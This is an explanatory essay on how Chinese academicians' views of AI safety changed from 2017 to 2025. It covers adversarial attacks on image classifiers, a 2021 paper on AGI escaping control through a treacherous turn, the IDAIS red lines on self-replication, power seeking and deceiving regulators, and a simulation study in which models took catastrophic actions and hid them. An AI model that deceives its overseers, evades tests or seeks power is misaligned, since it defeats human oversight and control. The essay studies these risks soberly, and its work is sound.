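# How Chinese academicians' views on AI safety changed from 2017 to the large language model era

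## Who are the academicians, and what did AI safety mean to them in 2017 and 2018?

Academicians (院士) are the elected members of China's two national academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE). They hold the title, one of the highest honours in Chinese science, for life. The title also brings influence, because the government asks academicians for advice on technology. Some were advising the government on artificial intelligence (AI) before China had a national AI plan.

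AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm. Depending on the speaker, that harm may be a self-driving car crash, a leak of personal data, or a system acting outside effective human oversight, which Chinese writers call 失控 (loss of control). In 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the national AI plan, the AI systems in wide use recognised faces, transcribed speech and recommended products. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then converse and write code, reached the general public only at the end of 2022. Academicians' earlier views are the baseline for judging whether they changed their minds after that.

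### The academies and their channels to government

CAS, founded in 1949, covers the natural sciences and some technical fields and runs about a hundred research institutes. CAE, founded in 1994, covers engineering, including medicine and agriculture. It has no comparable network of laboratories, and its members work in universities, companies and institutes. In both academies, the sitting members elect new ones. A scientist who works at a CAS institute is therefore not an academician unless elected.

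Academicians reach policymakers partly through studies that the academies carry out for the state. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and CAE academician, led one major CAE consulting project, on "AI 2.0", and later turned it into a book. Ministries also appoint academicians to advisory committees, and the leadership invites them to lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes laws between the full legislature's yearly sessions, and to the Politburo, the two dozen or so most senior leaders of the Communist Party. These lectures are formal and speakers keep close to national strategy, so a lecture is good evidence of what an academician thought fit to tell the leadership but weaker evidence of what he privately believed.

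### Two words with two meanings

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so translators have to choose. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version of the national plan by a group of China specialists, translates it as "safe" when describing how AI should develop, but as "security" and "secure" in the section on supervision. In an online discussion of the translators' essay, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a reader objected to the choice and retranslated the supervision section's heading as "AI safety supervision and evaluation system". Neither English word fits the whole section, which opens with national security and state secrets, where only "security" makes sense, and goes on to ethics and the testing of algorithms, where "safety" fits at least as well.

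"Controllable" (可控) is ambiguous in another way. Tan Tieniu, a CAS academician who works on computer vision, used it in two senses in a lecture to the NPC Standing Committee in autumn 2018, which DigiChina published in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). When Tan asked for an "independent and controllable" innovation ecosystem, he meant national control of a technology. His example was ZTE, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that the United States had cut off from American components earlier that year. When he asked for the "secure, controllable, and reliable" development of AI, he meant that people should keep the technology and its effects under control. National control doesn't guarantee this, since a dangerous program can run on chips made entirely in China. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) had noted in *China's Plan to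 'Lead' in AI*, the essay that accompanied the translation, that Chinese policymakers already saw reliance on foreign technology as a security risk.

### From "AI 2.0" to the national plan

The research agenda of the 2017 plan originated with Pan. According to a list of expert advisers from the Ministry of Education (2018), he had been president of Zhejiang University and then executive vice president of CAE from 2006 to 2014. He also headed the ministry's AI advisory group.

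Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued that earlier AI projects had failed because they did not suit the information environment of their time. Japan's "fifth-generation computer" consumed 850 million dollars in ten years without a breakthrough. Cyc, an American attempt to write down all of human common sense by hand, lost out to search engines and big data. The internet, cheap sensors and mass data had since changed the environment, and Pan proposed five directions for research to match:

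- intelligence drawn from big data
- "crowd intelligence", which pools the work of many people online
- "cross-media" systems that combine text, images and sound
- hybrids of human and machine intelligence
- autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles

Pan says little about risk here. He mentions warnings by famous scientists that AI "could spell the end of the human race", citing news reports about the physicist Stephen Hawking, but only to show how much attention AI was attracting after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He does not discuss whether the warnings are right. He later writes that machines may surpass people in specialised fields, but are unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. He offers no calculation for that figure. He concedes that deep-learning models are hard to explain, and treats this as a technical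 problem for researchers to solve.

The government took up the proposal quickly. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice about a meeting on 1 September 2016, records that the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned CAE to draw up an AI strategy up to 2030. At that meeting, the experts chose essentially Pan's five directions, plus new applications. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in July 2017, includes all five among the basic theories to develop, alongside advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. Pan (2018), in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, presented the plan's research goals alongside his own earlier papers. The issue's five subjects included interpretable deep learning but not safety as such.

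So an academician's proposal clearly shaped the research programme, but the 2016 paper contains almost nothing that could have served as a model for the plan's passages on risk. Creemers and colleagues saw the science ministry and its allied bureaucracy as the driving force behind the plan, and thought that some of its phrases were there to placate rival departments. The passages on risk are therefore official policy, not safe evidence of what Pan or any other academician thought.

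### Risk in the 2017 plan

The State Council described the risks of AI in general terms near the beginning of its AI development plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). It said AI may change the structure of employment, disturb law and social ethics, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. (The English translation has "legal and social theories", but the Chinese text has 伦理, ethics.) According to the plan, these effects could reach government, economic security, social stability and global governance, so China must take precautions early and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI. The plan does not define any of these three adjectives.

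Under its governance goals, China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas by 2020. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI safety (安全评估和管控能力; the translators again chose "security"). By 2030 the laws and norms were to be more complete. The economic goals for the same three years include a core AI industry of 150 billion, 400 billion and then 1 trillion yuan. The safety goals have no such figures, so it is hard to tell when China has met them.

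Under the part on supporting measures, officials were to settle who bears civil and criminal responsibility when an AI system does harm, beginning with self-driving vehicles and service robots, and to make systems traceable. They were also to write a code of conduct for people who design AI products and prepare for emergencies in complex situations. The part on supervision adds an early-warning mechanism and tests of systems' properties, including complexity, uncertainty and interpretability. It also gives priority to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

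The plan's closest reference to systems that escape human control is half a sentence on international cooperation, which names "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a problem that countries should study together. Marxist writers use the same Chinese word for alienation to describe a human creation that becomes a power over its makers, so it is reasonable to read the phrase as meaning robots that turn against people. But the plan includes no explanation, example, task or deadline for it. Elsewhere the State Council asked for human-machine hybrids whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level, and listed no safeguards beside that goal. The plan also includes research on keeping a "human in the loop", but to make the combined system perform better. It does not describe a machine that resists correction, or what to do about one.

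Even with that gap, the attention to regulation and ethics was substantial. Creemers and colleagues called it uncommonly foresighted, and in 2017 few governments had set a date by which they would be able to assess AI safety.

### The Strategic Advisory Committee

The plan also provided for a committee to advise on major AI decisions, and the science ministry announced its 27 members on 15 November 2017. According to profiles compiled by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, 17 of them were academicians, including Pan, the committee's head. The rest were three researchers, two professors and five people from industry.

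Two of the academicians, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, became prominent in the later debate. Gao is a video coding specialist at Peking University, and Zheng, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned about AI in 2025. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, was also important in what followed. He sat on the committee as a professor and is not an academician.

Membership gave these people access to policymakers, but it is hard to know what they did with it. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a newspaper that the committee's job was to give strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. CSET found Chinese press reports of only one other event that the whole committee attended after its first meeting. That event was in February 2019. The office in charge of carrying out the plan set up a separate national committee for governance. That committee's eight principles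 of June 2019, the *新一代人工智能治理原则*, include one on safety and controllability.

### Two lectures in 2018

Tan's lecture to the NPC Standing Committee is the fullest public statement by an academician from these years. Tan was also deputy secretary-general of CAS, and the committee's members would have to pass any law on AI.

Tan said that opinion on AI had split into an "angel camp", which expected a fourth industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and feared that it might set off a third world war. He joined neither camp, but he cited a February 2018 report in which 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the American company OpenAI, warned that malicious use of AI could endanger digital, physical and political security.

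Tan's own list of possible social problems begins with "loss of control over security" (安全失控), continues with failures of law, morals, ethics and privacy, and ends with speculation and a market bubble. Chinese scientists now use 失控 for AI systems beyond human oversight, but reading Tan's phrase as an early warning about rogue AI would give it a later meaning. He does not explain the phrase, and the examples that follow are mostly about how existing law should treat a new kind of product. They include a European proposal to treat advanced robots as "electronic persons", Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot, copyright in works made by AI, bias, and traffic rules for driverless cars.

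Tan's remarks on general AI support the narrower reading. He distinguished specialised AI, which handles one well-defined task and sometimes beats people at it, from general AI, which could move between tasks as the human brain does. He said general AI was "still in its starting phase" and that existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. He then listed popular misconceptions, including that AI was about to surpass human intelligence completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave people. He said such ideas would harm the development of AI and that scientists had a duty to correct them.

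Tan and Pan set the more dramatic fears aside largely because they expected AI to progress slowly. Neither argued that a machine with general intelligence would be easy to control or impossible to build, and Tan called human-level machine intelligence the ultimate goal of the field. A scientist who reasons this way can come to worry about control simply because progress is faster than expected, without any change in values.

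Tan also supported regulation. He told the legislators that China's lawmaking and risk management lagged behind its AI industry, and that this could become a major constraint on the industry. He pointed to work abroad, including the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which many AI researchers had signed in 2017. He did not discuss the several principles at the end of the list that deal with controlling far more capable systems. He recommended legislation, an open system of supervision, and research into AI's effects on society. He also wanted to calm the public's "panic" about AI, and he closed with an appeal to "run at top speed" and make China an AI superpower.

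Gao Wen lectured at a Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018. The official summary says that he explained the subject and made suggestions, but not what he suggested. The rest of the summary reports remarks by Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, who called for stronger efforts to foresee and prevent AI's potential risks and repeated the plan's formula of safe, reliable and controllable AI. Gao's advice may have influenced these remarks, but the summary doesn't show whether it did, so the lecture is not evidence of what Gao himself thought about safety in 2018.

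## What changed between the 2019 governance principles and ChatGPT?

In the three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, official Chinese documents moved from general statements about controllable AI to an explicit demand for human control. Over the same period, a few academicians began to describe in detail how AI might go wrong. There is little evidence that these academicians wrote the official documents.

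### The eight principles of June 2019

The national governance committee dates from February 2019. Its job, according to Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, was to deal with the legal and ethical issues that AI raises. On 17 June 2019 it published eight principles, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019):

- **Harmony and friendliness:** AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values.
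- **Fairness and justice:** developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
- **Inclusivity and sharing:** poorer regions and disadvantaged groups should benefit, and no company should monopolise data or platforms.
- **Respect for privacy:** people should know how others use their data and have a choice about it.
- **Safe and controllable:** see below.
- **Shared responsibility:** developers, users and beneficiaries should each answer for their part.
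- **Open collaboration:** disciplines, organisations and countries should work together on governance.
- **Agile governance:** see below.

Under the "safe and controllable" (安全可控) principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually open to audit, supervision and tracing. The translators rendered *anquan* as "secure/safe", which keeps both meanings of the word. Systems should also be robust and hard to tamper with, and China should be able to assess and manage their safety. Engineers could require most of this of any complex product. "Controllable" is one item in the list and is not defined, so it is unclear who must be able to stop a system, or how.

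"Agile governance" means adjusting the rules as the technology develops. The committee wanted officials and developers to promote innovation while looking for risks, and to apply the principles throughout a product's life. It also called for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". This is the principles' closest link to the later debate on frontier AI, but it commits China only to studying the risks.

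No individual signed the principles. According to China Daily, the committee consisted of AI and public policy experts from universities and research institutions, and it finalized the text after rounds of consultation and public suggestions. Its chairman, according to Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*, was Xue Lan, who is not an academician. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the number of members at seven in 2024. Another member, Zeng Yi, has belonged since 2019, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. Zeng works at a CAS institute but is not an academician. It is unclear who drafted the text or whether any academician contributed to it.

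One academician, Tan Tieniu, who had lectured to the legislature in 2018, later endorsed the principles in *Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems* (Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan, 2021). He and his two colleagues liked that the principles cover education, management and international cooperation as well as the AI systems themselves. Their own list of ten risks begins with threats to life and health, and also includes discrimination, fake news, unemployment and AI weapons. Their example of a threat to life is the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in Arizona in 2018. They wrote that Uber had set the car to ignore objects it took for leaves or plastic bags, to give passengers a smoother ride. The list does not include AI systems escaping human control. They held that AI had no free will and that people should, at this stage, treat it as a tool. Tan's published concerns had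 therefore changed little in three years.

The committee went further in September 2021, when it published a new ethics document that included "ensure that AI is always under human control" among its six norms. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, called this the first hint that concerns about frontier AI safety were entering policy discussion. He argued that when senior party leaders had spoken of "controllable" AI, the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The new norm clearly refers to human control of AI, but it was soft law from one ministry's committee and did not bind the party leadership.

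### Zhang Bo and the "third generation" of AI

Among the academicians, Zhang Bo of CAS made the most developed technical case that existing AI was unsafe. He had helped set up Tsinghua University's AI group in 1978, so his career had spanned both of the field's main approaches. *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020) treated these approaches as two generations, each with half of what a safe system needs.

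First-generation programs apply knowledge that people have written down as symbols and rules. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew its rules from 700,000 games by masters. People can follow such a program's reasoning because its symbols have meanings. But it works only in tidy settings with complete information, and people must enter most of the knowledge by hand.

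Second-generation programs learn from data, today mostly through deep learning, which uses networks of many layers of simple units. Training searches a large family F of possible functions for the one with the smallest average error:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for f in F

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is its correct label, and ℓ measures how wrong the answer f(x) is. As the number of examples grows, f* approaches the true relation between inputs and labels, but only if the choice of F and ℓ does not depend on the data, the number of examples is huge, and the examples are complete and free of noise.

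The method cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million pictures, from about 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. But real data are never complete or free of noise, so the mathematical guarantee does not hold in practice.

Zhang's team gave an image-recognition network a photograph of the Alps, which it labelled correctly with 94.39% confidence. They then calculated a small pattern of noise in ten steps and added it to the picture. The two images looked the same to a person, but the network labelled the altered one "dog" with 99.99% confidence.

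In another example, one unit in a network that classified birds responded most strongly to a small patch on the bird's head. It responded just as strongly to altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar patch, and the network classified them as birds too. The network had learned to detect a recurring fragment, not what a bird is. Because deep learning is a "black box", engineers may not find out which fragment a system relies on until it fails. That makes the system hard to control even if it has no aims of its own.

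The researchers did not think patches would be enough. Their own filter for removing hostile noise had won an international competition in 2017, but they conceded that most defences came from trial and error and that new attacks soon broke many of them. They proposed a third generation of AI that would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. In one design, a perception component would pass information up to a component that reasons with symbols, and stored knowledge would guide the step between them. Such a system would recognise a dog by its legs, head and tail. The other design would keep everything in numerical form, which computers process faster, including written knowledge that engineers would convert into numbers.

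Zhang's evidence for the problem is much stronger than his evidence for the proposed solution. Others can repeat the Alps experiment, whereas the third generation was a research programme, and the authors acknowledged that some of the early results were only partial. The programme also aimed to make AI more powerful. The authors thought that joining perception and reasoning could bring machines close to human intelligence, so they saw safety and capability as largely the same project.

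### "We have already lost control"

Zhang took this argument to a wider audience in June 2021. He told China Daily (Cheng, 2021, *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*) that innovation and safety governance were "equally important", that the industry would not develop healthily if AI had safety problems, and that existing algorithms were "very fragile".

He was blunter at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 10 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. He said people used to believe that machines would become a threat only when their intelligence approached that of humans. In the English version by Cui (2022), in *Experts*, he added that "we've started to lose control sooner than expected". In a closer translation, from Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, he said that control was already lost "while machines'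 intelligence remains so rudimentary".

The loss of control that Zhang thought had already happened was unpredictable software, not machines rebelling. His examples were programs that produce biased or false text and images against the user's wishes, systems that act destructively when someone attacks them, and deepfakes (convincing fake videos and pictures). He did say that science fiction scenarios might come to pass without precautions, and he mentioned potentially sentient robots. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) still found no established definition of 失控 for AI in Chinese writing, and its general definition covers both a thing failing to work as intended and people losing control of it.

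Zhang distinguished deliberate misuse (滥用) from accidents (误用) and proposed different remedies for each. He wanted legal limits and public scrutiny to address misuse, and rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance to address accidents. He did not ask for a slowdown and said that the industry should be free to develop in the right direction. Although the attacks on image recognition work regardless of his motives, he also had a commercial interest, as Logogram points out. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

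Pan Yunhe's and Tan's earlier reassurances assumed that control could wait because true AI was distant. Zhang also thought in 2018 that true AI was still distant, but in his speech he did not conclude from this that control could wait.

### Gao Wen and the 2021 paper on AGI

Gao Wen of CAE, who had lectured to the Politburo in 2018, was the last of seven co-authors on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). CAE's own journal published the paper, and a CAE consulting project on AI safety and "independent controllability" helped fund it, so the academy's advisory work covered both human control and national control of AI.

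The paper is good evidence that Gao was willing to endorse these ideas in public, but weaker evidence that he originated them. The sixth author, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who is not an academician, had been writing about machines that might surpass the human brain since 2015. The paper cites four works by Huang and none by Gao.

Liu and colleagues traced the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to three sources. The first is that people cannot interpret the models. If a machine diagnoses a patient and nobody knows which facts it used, doctors can judge its reliability only from statistics. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. Their examples are familiar engineering failures, such as a European rocket lost because a number was too large for its hardware. The third is "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) that people cannot control. People might control the first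 version of an AGI, but it could then redesign itself repeatedly until it was far beyond human understanding.

The paper proposed assessing an AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. On capability, it predicted a turning point when computers could design AI without people. On motivation, it borrowed the "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine may obey while it is weak and stop obeying once it is strong. Behaviour is the hardest to judge because an AGI could work out its own strategies, so good conduct in early tests would not show that it would stay safe later. This is the paper's most important point because the 2017 plan and the 2019 principles both relied on assessment, and an academician had now co-signed an argument that assessment might fail in the most dangerous case.

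For the research stage, the authors recommended work on interpretability and common standards for models, training, data and safety. They also called for explicit limits on what an AGI may do. The network that holds its values would be too complex to restrict directly, so engineers would add rules to the network that chooses its actions. A separate monitor would watch the sequence of actions and interrupt any that went against human values.

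For the stage of use, they took from Bostrom four ways to choose a machine's motives in advance:

- state its rules or goals directly
- limit its ambitions
- start with a well-motivated agent and make it more intelligent
- give it a procedure for working out the right norms

They saw problems with several of these. A machine told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles, and an agent with good motives might lose them if it became much more intelligent.

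Logogram calls the paper "rather meandering" and perhaps conceptually confused, and the Chinese text supports this criticism. The paper recommends meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly so that AGI can develop "autonomous consciousness" as humans do. It uses the same term for its third source of risk, but does not explain how this property can be both a research goal and a danger.

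The passage on giving AGI human values has a similar problem. It first describes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible method. These algorithms generate rules at random and keep the ones that score best. But the passage then describes human values as the product of a very long evolution that would be extremely hard to reproduce, and concludes that the mechanism could work only in a simulation of a whole brain. The paper also doesn't specify who would do the scoring or by what standard, so its solution to the control problem is less clear than its description of the problem.

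The paper nevertheless concluded that if AI set off an "intelligence explosion", the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and that people had to find countermeasures. Gao and his co-authors wanted a controlled explosion, with starting conditions that would keep the results acceptable to humans, and did not ask for a halt to AGI research. Sheehan observes that such arguments were not new in the international debate, and that the paper mattered because of Gao's standing with both scientists and the leadership.

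### A small academic topic

Academicians and other scholars in China were already writing about loss of control before ChatGPT. In *人工智能风险研究* (2020), Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at a CAS institute, described strong AI as a major future risk, argued that existing governance would struggle to contain AI's growing risks, and called for a new field of research on them. Gao and his co-authors complained that Chinese researchers and companies paid little attention to AGI safety.

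Very few academicians took up AI safety. Only Gao published a clear warning about AI that improves itself beyond human control. Zhang warned repeatedly about control, but mainly about the weaknesses of existing systems. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and CAS academician who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, according to Sheehan. Other academicians may have spoken in places that drew less notice, but Sheehan judged that extreme risks were still on the margins of both technical and policy debate in 2022. China's first two sets of AI regulations, from that period, covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required safety evaluations to stop politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content from spreading.

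## What have academicians said about frontier risk and red lines since 2023?

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, Andrew Yao signed a statement that AI might threaten humanity's survival within decades. Gao Wen was the only academician who had previously made a comparable statement, in the 2021 paper on AGI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call Yao one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks.

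Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who founded the AI institute AIR at Tsinghua University, has signed most of the same statements. Tsinghua AIR's notice *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes him as a foreign member of CAE but gives no election date, so he may not yet have held the title when he signed the first statement.

### Four founders and the Oxford statement

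Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The first meeting took place near Oxford shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its full statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre.

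The signatories wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. They added that even AI working as its designers intended could destabilise existing institutions.

The Oxford signatories asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines and shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but did not say what the lines should be. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The 2021 paper had relied mostly on engineering to keep AGI safe, whereas the signatories also wanted legal duties for developers.

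Zeng Yi, of the national governance committee, also signed. In May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement from the US-based Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, filled the gap. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines, which the signatories described as a first list:

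- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking:** no AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
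- **Cyberattacks:** no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The line on deception protects the other four, because tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if a system can hide them. Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a model could cross one before harming anyone. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are imprecise. The signatories acknowledged that researchers still had to turn the lines into practical tests.

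Developers would have to show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their rules to have access to global markets. That would amount to a trade sanction, which only governments can impose. According to IDAIS, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the statement on the second day. The organisers' account includes no names or commitments.

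Yao and Zhang both signed. Other Chinese signatories included Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, none of whom is an academician. Huang Tiejun signed, but Gao, his co-author on the 2021 paper, did not. RealAI's chief executive signed, but its chief scientist, Zhang Bo, did not. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories for the first four meetings, and Gao, Zhang Bo, Pan Yunhe, Tan Tieniu and Zheng Nanning are not among them. They may have disagreed, or the organisers may never have asked them.

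### Zhang Ya-Qin and Gao Wen in Shanghai, 2024

People who sign a joint statement can accept its text but might have written something different alone, and Zhang is a good example. On 5 July 2024, he and Gao both spoke at a forum on frontier AI safety in Shanghai, during the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, hosted the forum and published a summary (Concordia AI, 2024).

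Zhang was concerned about loss of control, misuse, AI in robots and other physical machines, and existential risk from AGI. He wanted developers to put 10% of their AI research into safety, although the statements he had signed in Oxford and Beijing called for at least a third. The summary does not explain the lower figure. He also proposed rules that vary with the level of risk, ways to identify AI-generated content, clear red lines and better international communication.

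Gao, by then director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, divided the risks of AGI into technical problems within the systems, dangers that come with further progress, and ethical problems from both proper use and misuse. To prevent them, he proposed more interpretable models, control over the values that models express, technical standards and international cooperation. Most of these ideas were already in the 2021 paper, but the speech is better evidence of Gao's own view because he presented them himself. Red lines appear in Concordia AI's summary of Zhang's proposals but not in its summary of Gao's.

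Joint papers also continued. In May 2024 the journal *Science* published "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", which warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. Yao and Xue were among its authors, and the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* also lists Zhang as one.

### Venice: why testing is not enough

The third IDAIS meeting, in September 2024, dealt mainly with enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked states to cooperate on safety and keep that cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

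They proposed early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down safely if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

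The reason for this was that tests give only a rough understanding of a model. A safety case might address the problem Gao and his co-authors raised in 2021, that a system's good behavior in tests may not last. But the Venice signatories also wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist. Until it does, a strict regulator could hardly approve a safety case for the most capable systems, so the rule would work much like a ban on them.

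The signatories also wanted an emergency plan for severe AI incidents, and research into ways for states to check each other's claims, such as independent audits, software records and devices built into AI chips. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

Yao signed the statement. IDAIS's records conflict on whether Zhang did. The organisers' report lists him as attending the meeting and one page marks him as a signatory, but his name is not on the list under the statement.

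### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, giving some of these people a formal platform. The institutions presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the CAS Institute of Automation, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks. Yao heads one of the laboratories, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

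Xue introduced the association, and Yao gave a keynote speech on the growth of technical safety teams in China. Fu promoted the association at another event in Paris and in a newspaper article. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build it: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng. Only Yao is an academician.

CnAISDA has few known powers. Singer and colleagues concluded from dozens of interviews that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions and that it also advised the government. They found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA does not test frontier models itself, although several of its members do.

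Fu said that the association had government support. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed this in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). This support does not give the association authority over companies. At the association's session at the World AI Conference that month, an industry alliance released new safety commitments in which it asked companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the commitments were voluntary and did not define those risks.

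The document that CnAISDA shared at its launch took up IDAIS proposals. Its English and Chinese versions both call for scientific consensus on red lines and refer to AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The English version also proposes "early warning thresholds" for such systems. The Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警) and does not mention thresholds, so it commits its readers in China to less.

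### Yao on deception and proof

Yao gave his own views in short remarks at conferences and in interviews. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He said the destruction might come from the nature of the computer itself or from malicious people.

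The prediction was conditional, and Yao also expected large benefits. He said at the same conference that if AI made everyone ten times as efficient, the world economy could grow from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*).

In June 2025 he warned, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," according to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American institute MIRI. He also called for attention to "existential risks".

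A month later, Yao told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, lacked theoretical guarantees. A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, but nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will behave safely whatever its users ask. Yao won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, where such proofs are standard. Zhang Bo made a similar point about deep learning, but he was discussing systems that make mistakes, while Yao was worried about systems that may become more intelligent than the people checking them.

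The two points strengthen each other, because without a proof developers have to rely on testing, and testing is unreliable if a system deceives its testers. The argument is weakest where it says that a more intelligent model "will" deceive people. Greater intelligence makes a model better at deception but does not explain why it would deceive anyone, and Yao gave no reason in his reported remarks. He did not treat the problem as hopeless, however, and told Jin that people everywhere could live better if governments and developers handled safety well.

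### Shanghai: from prediction to evidence

By then, researchers had some experimental evidence. Xu Wei, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Yao leads, co-wrote a March 2025 paper on AI agents in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI, the researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 large language models. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up. Models that were better at reasoning were often more prone to deceive. The simulations can't show how often this behaviour would occur in real use.

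The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with Yao's Qi Zhi Institute as a partner. Yao, Zhang and Xu signed the statement. In Oxford, the signatories had described loss of control as something future systems might bring, but now they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". "Propensity" means that systems sometimes do this, not merely that they could. Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, saw a greater sense of urgency in the change.

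The signatories asked for strict safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, and for research on systems that are safe by design. They also asked for global red lines that outsiders could verify. These would prohibit specific actions by AI, whereas the Beijing red lines had mostly covered abilities. Inspectors may find actions easier to check for, but a model with a dangerous ability would not cross a red line until it used that ability.

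### Zheng Nanning on AI that improves itself

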